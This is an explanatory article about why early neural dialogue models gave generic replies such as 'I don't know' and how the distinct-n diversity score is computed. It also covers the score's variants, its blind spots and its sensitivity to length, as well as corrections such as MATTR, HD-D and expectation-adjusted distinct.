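# Distinct-n scores and generic replies in neural dialogue models

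## Dialogue models, likelihood training and generic replies

A neural dialogue model is a neural network that learns from millions of human exchanges to reply to a message. The first such models appeared around 2015, and their builders soon noticed that they tended to answer any message with one of a few generic sentences, most often "I don't know". Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft measured this fault by counting the distinct words and word pairs in a system's output. That count, distinct-n, became the field's usual score for diversity.

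In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million conversation pairs from film subtitles. When they asked it "what is your name?", the top reply was "I don't know.", with a score of −0.91. "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir." followed at −0.92, then "Oh, my god!" at −0.97. "My name is Robert." was also a candidate, at −1.55. For a question about age, "I don't know." scored −0.79 and "Twenty-five." scored −1.64.

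Characters in films answer questions about their name and age with names and numbers, and the model had learned enough of this to include "Robert" and "John" among its candidates, though it ranked them below dull replies. Li and colleagues chose the lower-ranked replies by hand, so the example shows that specific answers were available, but not how many dull ones ranked between them and the top replies.

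### How the model turns a message into a reply

The design comes from machine translation. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) built a two-part network to translate English into French. The first part, the encoder, reads the source sentence one token at a time, where a token is a single occurrence of a word or punctuation mark. After each token, the encoder updates a list of 8,000 numbers. When the sentence ends, that list is all the network retains of it.

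The second half, the decoder, starts from the list and produces the output, again one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary, here 80,000 French words, and the probabilities sum to one. A separate procedure picks a word, which becomes the decoder's next input. This repeats until the procedure picks a special end-of-sentence symbol, which is also in the vocabulary.

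The same kind of network used for translation can also generate dialogue. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) fed it the conversation so far and had it produce the next turn. They described the model in their abstract as "optimizing the wrong objective function", since people converse to exchange information over many turns and the network only predicts the next one.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the message and on the reply's earlier tokens:

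$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}) = \prod_{k} p(\text{token}_k \mid \text{message}, \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{k-1})$$

In a hypothetical example, a model answering "How old are you?" gives "Five" a probability of 0.02 as the first word, then a full stop 0.6, then the end symbol 0.99. The reply "Five." therefore has probability 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.99, or about 0.012. This is the probability of that exact string of words, not the chance that the reply is true or that a person would like it. "I'm five." has its own probability.

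Each extra token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below one, so long replies come out less probable than short ones. Li and colleagues therefore ranked candidates by the average logarithm of their token probabilities, which gives the scores above. Scores closer to zero are better. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of −0.91 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.40, and −1.55 to 0.21. If both replies had five tokens, the first would be about 25 times as probable as the second.

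### What likelihood training maximises

A new network gives near-arbitrary probabilities. Training changes its internal parameters, 384 million of them in one of the translation networks, until the probabilities fit a collection of human examples. The quantity to maximise is the average, over all message–reply pairs in the collection, of

$$\log p(\text{human reply} \mid \text{message}).$$

Likelihood training, or maximum-likelihood estimation, is in practice a long series of word-prediction exercises. The network receives a message and the opening words of a person's actual reply, and training slightly adjusts the parameters to make the person's next word more probable. At every step the network is given the person's real words, even where it would have predicted different ones.

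The likelihood objective uses the human reply as its only standard. It does not reward a reply for being informative or for suiting the message better than it would suit others. This does little harm in translation, because the source sentence determines most of what a good output must contain. Li and colleagues suspected that the same objective was a poor fit for conversation, where acceptable replies to one message can have nothing in common.

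### Greedy search, beam search and sampling

Training gives a dialogue model probabilities over replies. A decoding method then uses these probabilities to produce a reply, and the choice of method matters a good deal for how generic the replies are.

Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step and never revises earlier choices, so it can miss the most probable reply as a whole. Suppose "I" has probability 0.6 as a first word and "At" has 0.4, but the best continuation after "I" has probability 0.5 and the best one after "At" has 0.9. Greedy search picks "I" and produces a reply with probability 0.30, although the best reply starting with "At" has probability 0.36.

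Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished replies. At every step it extends each of them with every word in the vocabulary and keeps only the best few results. The number it keeps is the beam size, and with a beam size of one, beam search is the same as greedy search. In the example above, a beam of two would find the better reply. In translation, Sutskever and colleagues got most of the benefit of beam search with a beam of two. Li and colleagues used a beam of 200, which also produces a long ranked list of finished replies, and "My name is Robert." comes from such a list. Greedy search and beam search both look for the reply with the highest probability under the model.

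Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so in the example it would begin with "At" four times in ten. Because it doesn't look for the most probable reply, two runs on the same message can give different replies, and an improbable word will occasionally appear.

### BLEU, and why it is weak for conversation

Researchers who took their model from translation also adopted that field's metric, BLEU, which compares a system's output with a reference written by a person. BLEU computes the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference, usually for n from one to four. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and penalizes outputs that are too short. Papers commonly report the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

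Overlap with a reference is a reasonable test when good outputs resemble each other, but good replies in a dialogue often don't. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) imagine a speaker who suggests seeing a movie. The human reference turns the idea down in favour of something active. A system that accepts and mentions that the film about Turing is out has replied sensibly, but it scores zero because the two replies share no words.

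Even human replies get low BLEU scores. In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015) scored human replies on Twitter against other suitable replies to the same messages and got 6.08. A translation-style system got 3.21, and replies picked at random got 0.33. Sutskever and colleagues' translations scored 34.8. The tasks and data differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that two good replies to the same message need not overlap much.

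The two groups disagree about what BLEU is still useful for. Liu and colleagues correlated the BLEU scores of individual replies with human ratings. For the usual four-word version, the correlation was 0.34 on Twitter conversations and 0.12 on technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. Two random halves of the human judges agreed at about 0.95. Sordoni and colleagues found that BLEU ranked whole systems in much the same order as human judges did. They had an average of 3.58 references per message and had tuned their systems towards BLEU. Both findings can be true, because averaging over thousands of replies may let a noisy score rank systems correctly even if it is of little use for judging a single reply.

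### What makes a reply generic

A generic reply fits almost any message and carries little information. Similarly, *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes such replies as universally relevant and with little meaning. A reply must meet both conditions to be generic. A short reply such as "Yes" is not generic, because it fits only certain questions and it answers them.

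In *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) use the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 maxims of cooperative conversation to distinguish generic replies from other faulty ones. If the question is "What color is grass?", the reply "Grass is purple." is informative but false, "I like pizza." is off topic, and "is green grass usually." is garbled. "I don't know." is fluent, on topic and may be honest, but it breaks the maxim of quantity, that speakers should be informative. Khayrallah and Sedoc count this as a fault only when the system could have given a better answer, so "I don't know" is a good reply when nobody knows the answer.

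An irrelevant reply doesn't fit the message, whereas a generic one could fit many messages, but in practice a reply can be both. In Li and colleagues' example, one reply to "How old are you?" is "I'm fine.", a stock phrase that would pass in many conversations but doesn't answer this question.

Repetition is a separate fault from blandness, and it matters for any score that counts different words. A repetitive reply reuses the same words or repeats the user's message. Huang, Zhu and Gao (2020), in *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems*, mention such echoing alongside bland replies as a symptom of the same weakness in understanding. A bland reply such as "I don't know" repeats no words, and a single instance doesn't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues remark that an occasional reply of this kind might pass unnoticed in natural conversation. The repetition appears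 only when a model gives the same reply to message after message.

Refusals also differ from generic replies. A system that declines a request for a stranger's home address is responding to that particular request, and the same words would make no sense as an answer to "What color is grass?" The literature often calls generic replies "safe", meaning that they are non-committal and a speaker can say them without risk of being wrong or out of place, not that they prevent harm. The same replies are also called "dull", "bland" and "universal". People produce them too. Huang and colleagues point out that someone who has lost track of a conversation but has to respond will often use one.

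### The first reports

Three papers from 2015 described the behaviour before anyone had a number for it, and Li and colleagues credit all three.

Sordoni and colleagues worked with Twitter conversations and observed that their system's outputs tended to be "generic or commonplace", though often plausible. This is only indirect evidence about neural models that write their own replies, because their network scored candidates supplied by a translation-style system or a search through existing tweets. Some of the blandness may have come from those candidates.

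Vinyals and Le used a network that generated its replies. They trained one model on an IT helpdesk's chat logs and another on film subtitles, and listed among the drawbacks that the model gave "simple, short, sometimes unsatisfying answers". They thought its lack of a consistent personality was perhaps a more serious problem. When asked about its job in two different wordings, it answered first that it was a lawyer and then that it was a doctor. Their subtitle model did answer the question about its name, with "i 'm julia", so a model trained on subtitles needn't fail on this question. The comparison can't show why it succeeded where Li and colleagues' model failed, because the two models differed in size and amount of training data, and Vinyals and Le describe both greedy and beam search without specifying which produced their sample conversations.

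Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015) gave the fullest early account of generic replies in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, and believed they were the first to discuss the problem in detail. They trained their model on film scripts. With beam search, most of its replies were generic, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". When they sampled instead, the same model produced a variety of topic-specific words and often seemed to stay on the subject. They gave no counts for either observation, but because only the decoding method changed, the comparison suggests that the network had learned more than generic phrases.

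Serban and colleagues also chose not to use BLEU on their beam-search output. Most tokens in their data were punctuation marks and pronouns, and they argued that an overlap score would mainly reward a system for getting those right, regardless of its nouns and verbs. Li and colleagues kept BLEU and added two scores, distinct-1 and distinct-2, which measure the variety of single words and word pairs.

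## How a distinct-n score is computed and what it counts

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a system's output divided by the size of that output. To compute it, a researcher collects the system's replies, splits them into tokens and counts each different n-gram once to get the numerator. A score near 1 means that hardly any n-gram is repeated, and a score near 0 means that the same ones recur often.

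Distinct-1 is the same measure as the type-token ratio in linguistics, where each different word of a text, counted once, is a type. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) traces the ratio to work by Johnson in 1944 and Templin in 1957. Researchers used it to follow children's language development, and a low value could point to a limited vocabulary.

### Dividing by words or by n-grams

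Li and colleagues pooled all the replies that a system gave to their test messages, counted the different unigrams and the different bigrams, and divided both counts by the total number of generated words:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{different } n\text{-grams in all replies}}{\text{words in all replies}}$$

Dividing by length was meant to keep a system from scoring higher just for writing longer sentences, but it overcorrects. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows that the score falls sharply as sentences get longer.

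Many later papers divide by the number of n-grams instead. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), which is about a newer kind of text generator, gives the formula explicitly. In words, it is

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{different } n\text{-grams in all replies}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in all replies, repeats included}}$$

The two formulas give the same score for single words but not for word pairs, because a three-word reply contains only two pairs. If replies average L words and none is shorter than n, the 2015 score equals the later one multiplied by (L − n + 1)/L. The 2015 distinct-2 score cannot exceed 0.67 for three-word replies, however varied they are, while the limit for twenty-word replies is 0.95. Two papers can report different quantities as "distinct-2", and the two scores differ most for the short replies that early dialogue models tended to give.

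Real scores are often tiny. Li and colleagues' ordinary likelihood-trained model scored 0.0056 on distinct-1 and 0.0136 on distinct-2 when tested on about 2,000 film-dialogue messages. If its replies averaged seven words (the paper gives no average, so this is an assumption), it produced about 14,000 words, with only about 78 different words and 190 different pairs of adjacent words.

### An example with five replies

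Suppose two systems answer the same five messages. System A says "i don't know" every time. System B says "not long enough", "i sure hope so", "like two weeks ago", "ask my brother" and "how old are they". The reply "ask my brother" is invented, and the other four are slightly edited from examples that Li and colleagues published for systems they had modified to avoid generic replies.

| | System A | System B |
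|---|---|---|
| Words | 15 | 18 |
| Different words | 3 | 18 |
| **Distinct-1** | **0.20** | **1.00** |
| Bigrams | 10 | 13 |
| Different bigrams | 2 | 13 |
| **Distinct-2, over bigrams** | **0.20** | **1.00** |
| **Distinct-2, over words** | **0.13** | **0.72** |

System A's three words and two word pairs each occur five times, so only a fifth of its words and a fifth of its word pairs are distinct. System B never repeats a word, but its distinct-2 score is 0.72 when distinct word pairs are divided by total words. This is the highest score that five replies of these lengths can reach.

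System A's score of 0.20 depends on the number of messages as well as on the system. A system that gives the same reply to every message, with no word repeated within that reply, scores one divided by the number of messages. With 2,000 messages, System A would score 0.0005 for the same behaviour. System B's score would also fall, because thousands of words of English will repeat common words such as "i" and "the".

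### Pooling replies and averaging within them

Both scores in the example come from pooling all five replies before striking out repeats. The alternative is to compute the ratio for each reply separately and average the results. "i don't know" has three words, all different, so its ratio is 1.0. The average for System A is then 1.0, the same as for System B. A reader who saw only this average would conclude that the two systems were equally varied.

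Averaging distinct-n scores within replies measures whether each reply repeats itself, so "no no no no" gets a distinct-1 score of 0.25. To detect stock answers, the scorer has to compare replies with each other.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the gap, since it reports several diversity measures for the same 6,700 user queries. The type-token ratio within each query averages 0.753, and a ratio over a sliding window of 50 tokens is 0.878. The pooled distinct-2 is 0.223. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the pooled one counts word pairs and the others count words. But a large collection of text nearly always has more different word pairs than different words, so a pooled distinct-1 would probably have been even lower.

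*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* uses a pooled ratio instead of a moving average because a moving average can miss repetition between distant parts of the output. The paper also fixes the sample at 40,000 for each n-gram length to limit the effect of output length on the score.

Researchers also have to decide which replies to pool. Li and colleagues pooled one reply to each conversation in a test set, a setting that *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) calls "Test Set Diversity". This tests whether a system varies its replies from one conversation to another. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022), researchers instead sampled five replies to a single message, and kept sampling until the five reached a distinct-n of 0.98. This tests whether a system can give several different replies to the same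 message.

A system can have a high distinct-n score across the test set and a low one across several replies to one message, or the reverse. A system that gives each message its own fixed, specific answer scores high across the test set, but scores only about 0.20 on five replies to one message because all five are identical. A system that always draws from the same five stock phrases ("i don't know", "oh my god", "come on" and so on) may give five varied replies to one message, but its score across 2,000 messages is close to zero. The score across messages is therefore the relevant one for generic replies.

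Other papers pool at levels in between. *TalkMatrix* (2026), on writing dialogue for fictional characters, pools the six dialogues of each character and then averages over the characters in a scenario. With so little text in each pool, the scores are high. Distinct-2 was 0.9696 for the system and 0.9640 for randomly selected dialogues. The system scored higher in 20 of 25 scenarios, but the high random baseline left little room for a larger gain. For long-document question answering, *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) computes distinct-n for each document and sums the scores. This total can exceed 1, and it grows with the number of documents even if the writing stays the same.

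The same paper joins all its texts end to end before listing the n-grams. This creates word pairs that no one wrote, made of the last word of one text and the first word of the next. If System A's replies are joined, they contain a third bigram, "know i", and distinct-2 becomes 3 out of 14, or 0.21 instead of 0.20. The effect is small here, and it shrinks as the texts get longer. *TalkMatrix* avoids it by not counting n-grams that cross from one dialogue to the next.

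### What counts as a word

A program must split text into tokens before it can count n-grams, and programs do this differently. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, defines a token as a letter followed by any number of letters, apostrophes or hyphens. "Tom's" and "human-computer" are therefore one token each, while numbers and punctuation marks are not tokens. The paper also lowercases everything first, so that "How" and "how" are one type, and warns that such choices "change results quietly".

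Counting punctuation marks as tokens can change a system's score. If each of System B's replies ends in a full stop, except for the last, which ends in a question mark, System B has 23 tokens and 20 types. Its distinct-1 drops from 1.0 to 0.87, even though its words are the same. Its distinct-2 stays at 1.0 because each mark follows a different word. System A stays at 0.20 on both because its five replies remain identical however the program tokenizes them.

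Many current language models use subword tokens, which are pieces of words. Rare words split into pieces that also occur in other words, so there are more tokens and the types repeat more often. In *DeformAr* (2025), the type-token ratio of names fell after such splitting in both an English and an Arabic dataset, and fell more in English. A distinct-1 score computed on a model's own tokens is therefore usually lower than one computed on whole words, and the two shouldn't be compared directly.

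Researchers sometimes merge words on purpose. *Diversifying Task-oriented Dialogue Response Generation with Prototype Guided Paraphrasing* (2020), a paper on systems for tasks such as booking hotels, counts the name "West Side Hotel" as one token. Every acceptable reply has to contain the name, so it would be odd for its three words to affect a variety score.

### What distinct-2 adds

Distinct-1 depends only on the words a system uses, whereas distinct-2 also depends on how it combines them. If one system replies "do you know" to three messages, and another replies "do you know", "you do know" and "know you do", both produce nine words, three of them different, and have a distinct-1 of 0.33. The first system has two different bigrams out of six, so its distinct-2 is also 0.33. The second has five out of six, or 0.83, because only "you do" occurs twice.

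Most papers report both distinct-1 and distinct-2 because the two scores respond differently to repetition. English sentences reuse a small stock of function words, such as "the" and "of", whatever their subject, and this pushes distinct-1 down in any large sample. Word pairs repeat less often. On Twitter messages, Li and colleagues' ordinary model scored 0.023 for distinct-1 and 0.107 for distinct-2. A phrase that recurs word for word lowers both scores, but only distinct-2 rewards new combinations of ordinary words.

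Some researchers use longer n-grams. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) computed distinct-4 on sets of solutions that a language model had sampled for mathematics problems. As they raised a training setting that pushes the model to explore, distinct-4 rose at every step, from 0.21 to 0.43. Accuracy rose from 78.9% to 79.5%, then dropped to 77.8% at the strongest setting. Longer n-grams are of little use for very short replies, though, because a three-word reply has no 4-grams.

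### What the count leaves out

Distinct-n is computed from the replies alone, so randomly reassigning them to different messages would not change the score. A reply that doesn't fit its message earns as much credit as a correct one. In Li and colleagues' data, for example, a Twitter user asked how long it takes to learn a drill, and System B, the modified system, answered "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which would have suited a question about when something happened.

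Low scores can be misleading for the same reason. A system that correctly answers 2,000 yes-or-no questions with "yes" or "no" uses two distinct words in 2,000 and gets a distinct-1 score of 0.001, though none of its replies is generic.

Word order has no effect on distinct-1, so "know don't i" scores the same as "i don't know", and shuffling all of a system's words across all of its replies would not change the score. Shuffling usually raises distinct-2.

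Distinct-n doesn't measure meaning either. "i don't know" and "i haven't a clue" together have seven words of six types, for a distinct-1 of 0.86, although a person who got them as answers would learn nothing from either. Li and colleagues report in a footnote that they tried adding a technique that favours candidates unlike those already chosen. It increased variety of wording but not of meaning, and did not improve performance.

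Finally, distinct-n does not depend on how often a system uses each word if the number of different words and the length stay the same. This is probably the least obvious of the four omissions, and it can reverse the conclusion about whether a text has become more or less varied.

### Richness and evenness

Distinct-1 measures how many distinct words a text uses relative to its length, but not how evenly it uses them. Ecologists make a similar distinction between richness, the number of species, and evenness, how equally the animals are spread over those species. Suppose two 100-word texts each contain ten distinct words. The first uses each word ten times, while the second uses one word 91 times and the other nine once each. Both score 0.10, although the second text is almost entirely one word.

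Entropy measures take the frequencies into account. Let p_i be the share of a text's tokens that belong to type i. Shannon entropy is

$$H_1 = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and gives the average unpredictability of a word drawn from the text, in bits. It is 3.32 bits for the even text and 0.72 for the lopsided one. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports it alongside distinct-n for this kind of reason, to describe how unpredictable a model's wording is overall.

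Shannon entropy belongs to a family, the Rényi entropies, whose members give different weight to common and rare words:

- H₀ is the logarithm (base 2) of the number of types. It is pure richness. For a text of N words, distinct-1 equals 2 to the power H₀, divided by N, so at a fixed length the two carry the same information.
- H₂, the collision entropy, is −log₂ of the sum of the squared shares. That sum is the probability that two words drawn at random from the text, independently, are the same word. Frequent words dominate it.
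- H∞, the min-entropy, is −log₂ of the share of the single most common word, and depends on nothing else.

In the example, collision entropy is 3.32 bits for the even text and 0.27 for the lopsided one, where two draws give the same word about 83% of the time. Collision entropy also tends to rise with the number of types, so it doesn't measure evenness alone. System A uses each of its three words five times, which is perfectly even, but its collision entropy is only 1.58 bits, against 4.17 for System B.

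Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, found a case where richness and collision entropy don't rise and fall together, as one would expect them to most of the time. The experiment used GPT-2, a small English language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The model wrote continuations of passages from novels and children's stories, trained on what it had written, and repeated the process for nine generations. Srivastava measured the original model and the ninth generation with the same sampling procedure, in five runs. In the condition described here, the model sampled its training text from its own probabilities, without cutting off unlikely words.

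The first 13,000 words of the ninth generation's output contained 24% fewer distinct words than the original model's, so the output had become less varied by distinct-1 or any other count of vocabulary. But it had become more varied by collision entropy, which was 0.91 bits higher, meaning that the chance of drawing the same word twice had nearly halved.

The most common words explain this. In longer samples of the same output, "the" fell from 4.94% of all words to 1.81%. The ten most common words of the original output, all function words like "and" and "of", account for slightly more than the whole fall in collision probability. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common word types from both texts, every entropy measure went down. So the model had both lost rare words and used function words less often, and each measure captured one of these changes. A drop in "the" of this size need not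 be an improvement and may well be a sign of broken grammar, which counts of single words can't test.

The length of the window matters too. Over 100-word windows, the average type-token ratio rose from 0.746 to 0.841. In the whole texts, cut to equal length, the number of types fell by 43%. An ordinary 100-word passage contains "the" about five times, and four of those are repeats. With "the" down to about two, the passage has room for other words and its ratio goes up. Over tens of thousands of words this matters much less, because "the" adds one type whether it occurs a thousand times or three thousand, and the count depends on how many rarer words the model still uses. The change in vocabulary at different sample lengths, worked out from Srivastava's H₀ figures, shows the reversal:

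| Words sampled from each text | Change in types, generation 0 to 9 |
|---|---|
| 500 | +16% |
| 1,000 | +14% |
| 3,000 | −2% |
| 5,000 | −9% |
| 13,000 | −24% |
| 40,000 | −39% |

Scoring these models on short passages would have shown a growing vocabulary. Averaging scores within replies has the same problem, because it also compares words only with nearby words.

Distinct-2 barely changed in a rerun that started from a GPT-2 already adapted to real text, falling from 0.55 to 0.53 after nine generations while distinct-1 fell from 0.086 to 0.048. When the model instead sampled its training text only from the most likely words, those making up 80% of the probability at each step, distinct-1 fell to 0.006, distinct-2 to 0.04, and collision entropy from 6.86 to 5.65 bits. Distinct-n was built to measure this kind of collapse into repetition, and here any of the three scores would have led to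 the same conclusion.

This is one study of small models. The largest model that Srivastava retrained on its own output had 1.48 billion parameters, the texts were literary rather than conversational, and no human judges rated them. The split between richness and evenness also depends on the sampling temperature during training. A temperature above 1 flattens the model's probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. With GPT-2, the split appeared at temperatures between about 0.93 and 1.03. All the measures fell at lower temperatures and rose at higher ones.

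A model can also show this split without having got worse. When Srivastava trained GPT-2 on human-written books, it lost about 36% of its types at 13,000 words and its most common word became less dominant, much as in the self-training runs. But its predictions of an unseen novel improved, whereas the self-trained model's predictions of the same novel became 3.8 times worse, as measured by perplexity.

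## Why longer text gets a lower score

A long text usually has a lower distinct-n score than a short one by the same writer or system, because a text gains fewer new words as it goes on. The most common words, such as "the" and "of", appear within the first few sentences. After that, each repeat raises the total number of words but not the number of different words.

*Hart and Risley critique*, which criticises how Hart and Risley measured children's vocabulary, demonstrates this with one text counted over one to four pages. Dividing types by tokens gives the last column:

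| Pages counted | Tokens | Types | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 582 | 215 | 0.37 |
| 1–2 | 1,222 | 320 | 0.26 |
| 1–3 | 1,767 | 428 | 0.24 |
| 1–4 | 2,276 | 518 | 0.23 |

The second page added 640 tokens but only 105 new types. Over four pages of the same text, the ratio of types to tokens fell by more than a third.

Heaps' law describes this slowdown. According to *Heaps' law and Heaps functions in tagged texts* (2020), the number of types in a text of N tokens grows in proportion to N^h, where h is between zero and one. The first and last rows of the table fit an h of about 0.64. At that value, doubling the length of a text increases the number of types by 56% and lowers the type-token ratio by 22%.

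Li and colleagues divide by the number of words, which would cancel the effect of length exactly if twice as much text contained twice as many different words. Real text contains fewer, so longer output gets a lower score. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* points out that reply length is very easy to change during decoding, for example by adjusting the penalty on long outputs, so a developer can make one system appear to outperform another just by shortening its replies.

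Replacing the ratio with an entropy measure doesn't remove the problem. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024), a study of six collections of over a billion words each, notes that both measures depend heavily on sample size.

### What language researchers did about length

Psychologists noticed this problem decades before neural dialogue models existed. Chotlos found in 1944 that a child's ratio of distinct words to total words falls as the child speaks more, according to *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*. Mann measured the effect in adults in *The Quantitative Differentiation of Samples of Written Language*. Mann asked 24 university freshmen and 24 hospital patients with schizophrenia to write 2,800 words each about their lives. The freshmen's average ratio was 0.71 over 100-word segments and 0.33 over the full 2,800 words. The patients' ratios were 0.66 and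 0.28.

Mann concluded that ratios are comparable only if they come from the same number of tokens, and used 100-word segments so that studies with texts of different lengths could compare results. The choice of segment length affects the results, though. Within each group, the correlation between a writer's average over segments and their ratio over the full text was only 0.62, so the two methods often ranked people differently.

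Other researchers kept comparing ratios from samples of unequal size. In *Type/Token Ratios*, Richards found that the ratio often failed to distinguish children at very different stages of language development, and could even fall as children got older. Richards attributed this to sample size, since larger samples tend to have lower ratios.

One kind of correction changes the formula for the ratio, for example by dividing the number of types by the square root of the number of tokens. In their 2004 book *Lexical Diversity and Language Development*, Malvern and colleagues argued that these versions also fail, and proposed a measure called D. Their software takes hundreds of samples of 35 to 50 words from a transcript and fits a theoretical curve to the ratios. In a review of the book, McCarthy (2005) called D the best measure available for short texts but doubted that it could become a standard.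 Malvern and colleagues vouched for it only for texts of up to "a few hundred" words. Owen and Leonard had obtained different values of D when they divided transcripts into samples of 100, 250 and 500 words.

The measures that have lasted reduce every text to a common length or avoid using its full length:

- The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) takes the ratio of words 1 to 100, then of words 2 to 101, and so on to the end, and averages them. Many studies use a window of 50 words. Covington (2007), in *MATTR User Manual*, described it as independent of text length. It does depend on the size of the window, as Covington Innovations acknowledges.
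- The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD), which *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010) set out to validate, reads through a text until the ratio drops below 0.72, notes how many words that took, and starts again from the next word. It then repeats the procedure from the end of the text and averages the lengths. A score of 80 means that a typical stretch lasts about 80 words before more than 28% of them are repeats.
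- HD-D is the expected type-token ratio of a random sample of 42 words from the text. In a 100-word text, a word that occurs once has a 42% chance of being in the sample, and a word that occurs five times has a 94% chance. Adding up these chances for every type and dividing by 42 gives the score.

In *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, Bestgen tested ten measures on two collections of essays by learners of English, 188 in one and 223 in the other. Bestgen cut each essay to a fixed length, took smaller samples from it, and checked whether the score stayed the same, using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when length makes no difference. The plain ratio and the arithmetical corrections to it did very poorly. MATTR and MTLD were nearly always above 0.90, and HD-D was close to 1 in every test except one whose design puts it at a disadvantage.

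The results still depended on the window, threshold or sample size. When Bestgen varied these settings, the best measures' agreement on how the texts compared barely exceeded 0.90. Moving windows also miss a system's repeated "I don't know" when the repetitions are thousands of words apart. HD-D avoids this problem because its random samples can combine words from anywhere in the output.

### The expected number of types

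*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* took a different approach, which was to keep the count of different words and change what it is divided by. Suppose that a source draws words at random from a vocabulary of V words, all equally likely. The chance that a single draw misses a particular word, such as "apple", is (V − 1)/V. The chance that C independent draws all miss it is ((V − 1)/V)^C, so the chance that it appears at least once is one minus that. This is the same for all V words, and adding up the V chances gives the expected number of types:

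$$E = V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]$$

The paper recommends a vocabulary of 30,522, the size used by the language model BERT. With that vocabulary the formula gives:

| Words drawn (C) | Expected types | Distinct-1 | Rise in expected types if C doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 984 | 0.98 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 8,527 | 0.85 | 72% |
| 20,000 | 14,672 | 0.73 | 52% |
| 50,000 | 24,591 | 0.49 | 19% |
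| 100,000 | 29,369 | 0.29 | 4% |

The source is the same in every row, and no other source with this vocabulary would be expected to produce more types, yet its distinct-1 score falls from 0.98 to 0.29. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of different words N by the expected number:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{E}$$

Under expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), a source that draws every word with equal probability scores about 1 at any length. A system that produces 2,000 different words in 10,000 has a distinct-1 score of 0.20 and an EAD of 0.23. One that produces 6,000 different words in 100,000 has a distinct-1 score of only 0.06 but an EAD of 0.20, so the two systems are nearly equal in variety by EAD.

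In real text, some words are much more likely than others. The ideal denominator would use each source's actual word probabilities, but *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* found no efficient way to calculate it. The paper instead hypothesises that length affects real text in roughly the same proportion as it affects a source whose words are all equally likely.

The last column of the table suggests that this can hold only over a middle range of lengths. Doubling the text raised the number of types by about 56% in the page-by-page count, and the figures for Mann's freshmen imply a rise of about 70%. The even source gains types at those rates when the starting length is between 10,000 and 20,000 words. In much shorter samples, its expected number of types nearly doubles when the length doubles, so EAD is almost the same as distinct-1 and falls with it. The freshmen's ratio fell from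 0.71 to 0.33 between 100 and 2,800 words, and their EAD would fall from 0.71 to 0.34.

In very long samples, the expected number of types hardly grows, and EAD approaches the actual number of types divided by the vocabulary size. A system can then raise its score by writing more. The range of lengths over which EAD works depends on the source and on how the text is tokenized. Subword vocabularies are finite, so new types run out sooner than with whole words.

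The paper's own check used sets of 2,000 equal-length sentences from film subtitles and from an artificial source. The artificial source spreads its probability almost evenly over 30,522 words, so a steady EAD there follows from the formula and is not evidence about real language. The subtitles are a better test, but sets of 2,000 sentences with five to ten words each contain 10,000 to 20,000 words, the range where EAD should work best.

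According to the paper's main text, EAD stayed level as length increased on subtitles and Reddit but declined on Twitter. The paper suggests that Twitter's limit on message length leads users to say more in fewer words, and it advises against using EAD on such data to judge systems that write longer replies. Its appendix, however, describes EAD as consistent on every collection tested, including Twitter.

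### EAD against human ratings

*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* compared ten dialogue generation methods on two datasets, DailyDialog (everyday conversations) and OpenSubtitles, to test whether EAD matches people's judgements better than distinct-1. Crowd workers rated the diversity of sets of 15 replies, with 100 sets per method and at least three workers per set. The table shows how closely each automatic score followed the average ratings. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the rankings.

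| Dataset | Correlation | Distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| | Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| | Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| OpenSubtitles | Pearson | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| | Spearman | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| | Kendall | 0.51 | 0.56 |

EAD did better on all six comparisons. Most of the gains are small, and the two large ones are in the DailyDialog rankings. There, for example, two methods tied at 2.35% on distinct-1, but EAD ranked the one with longer replies higher, as the raters did.

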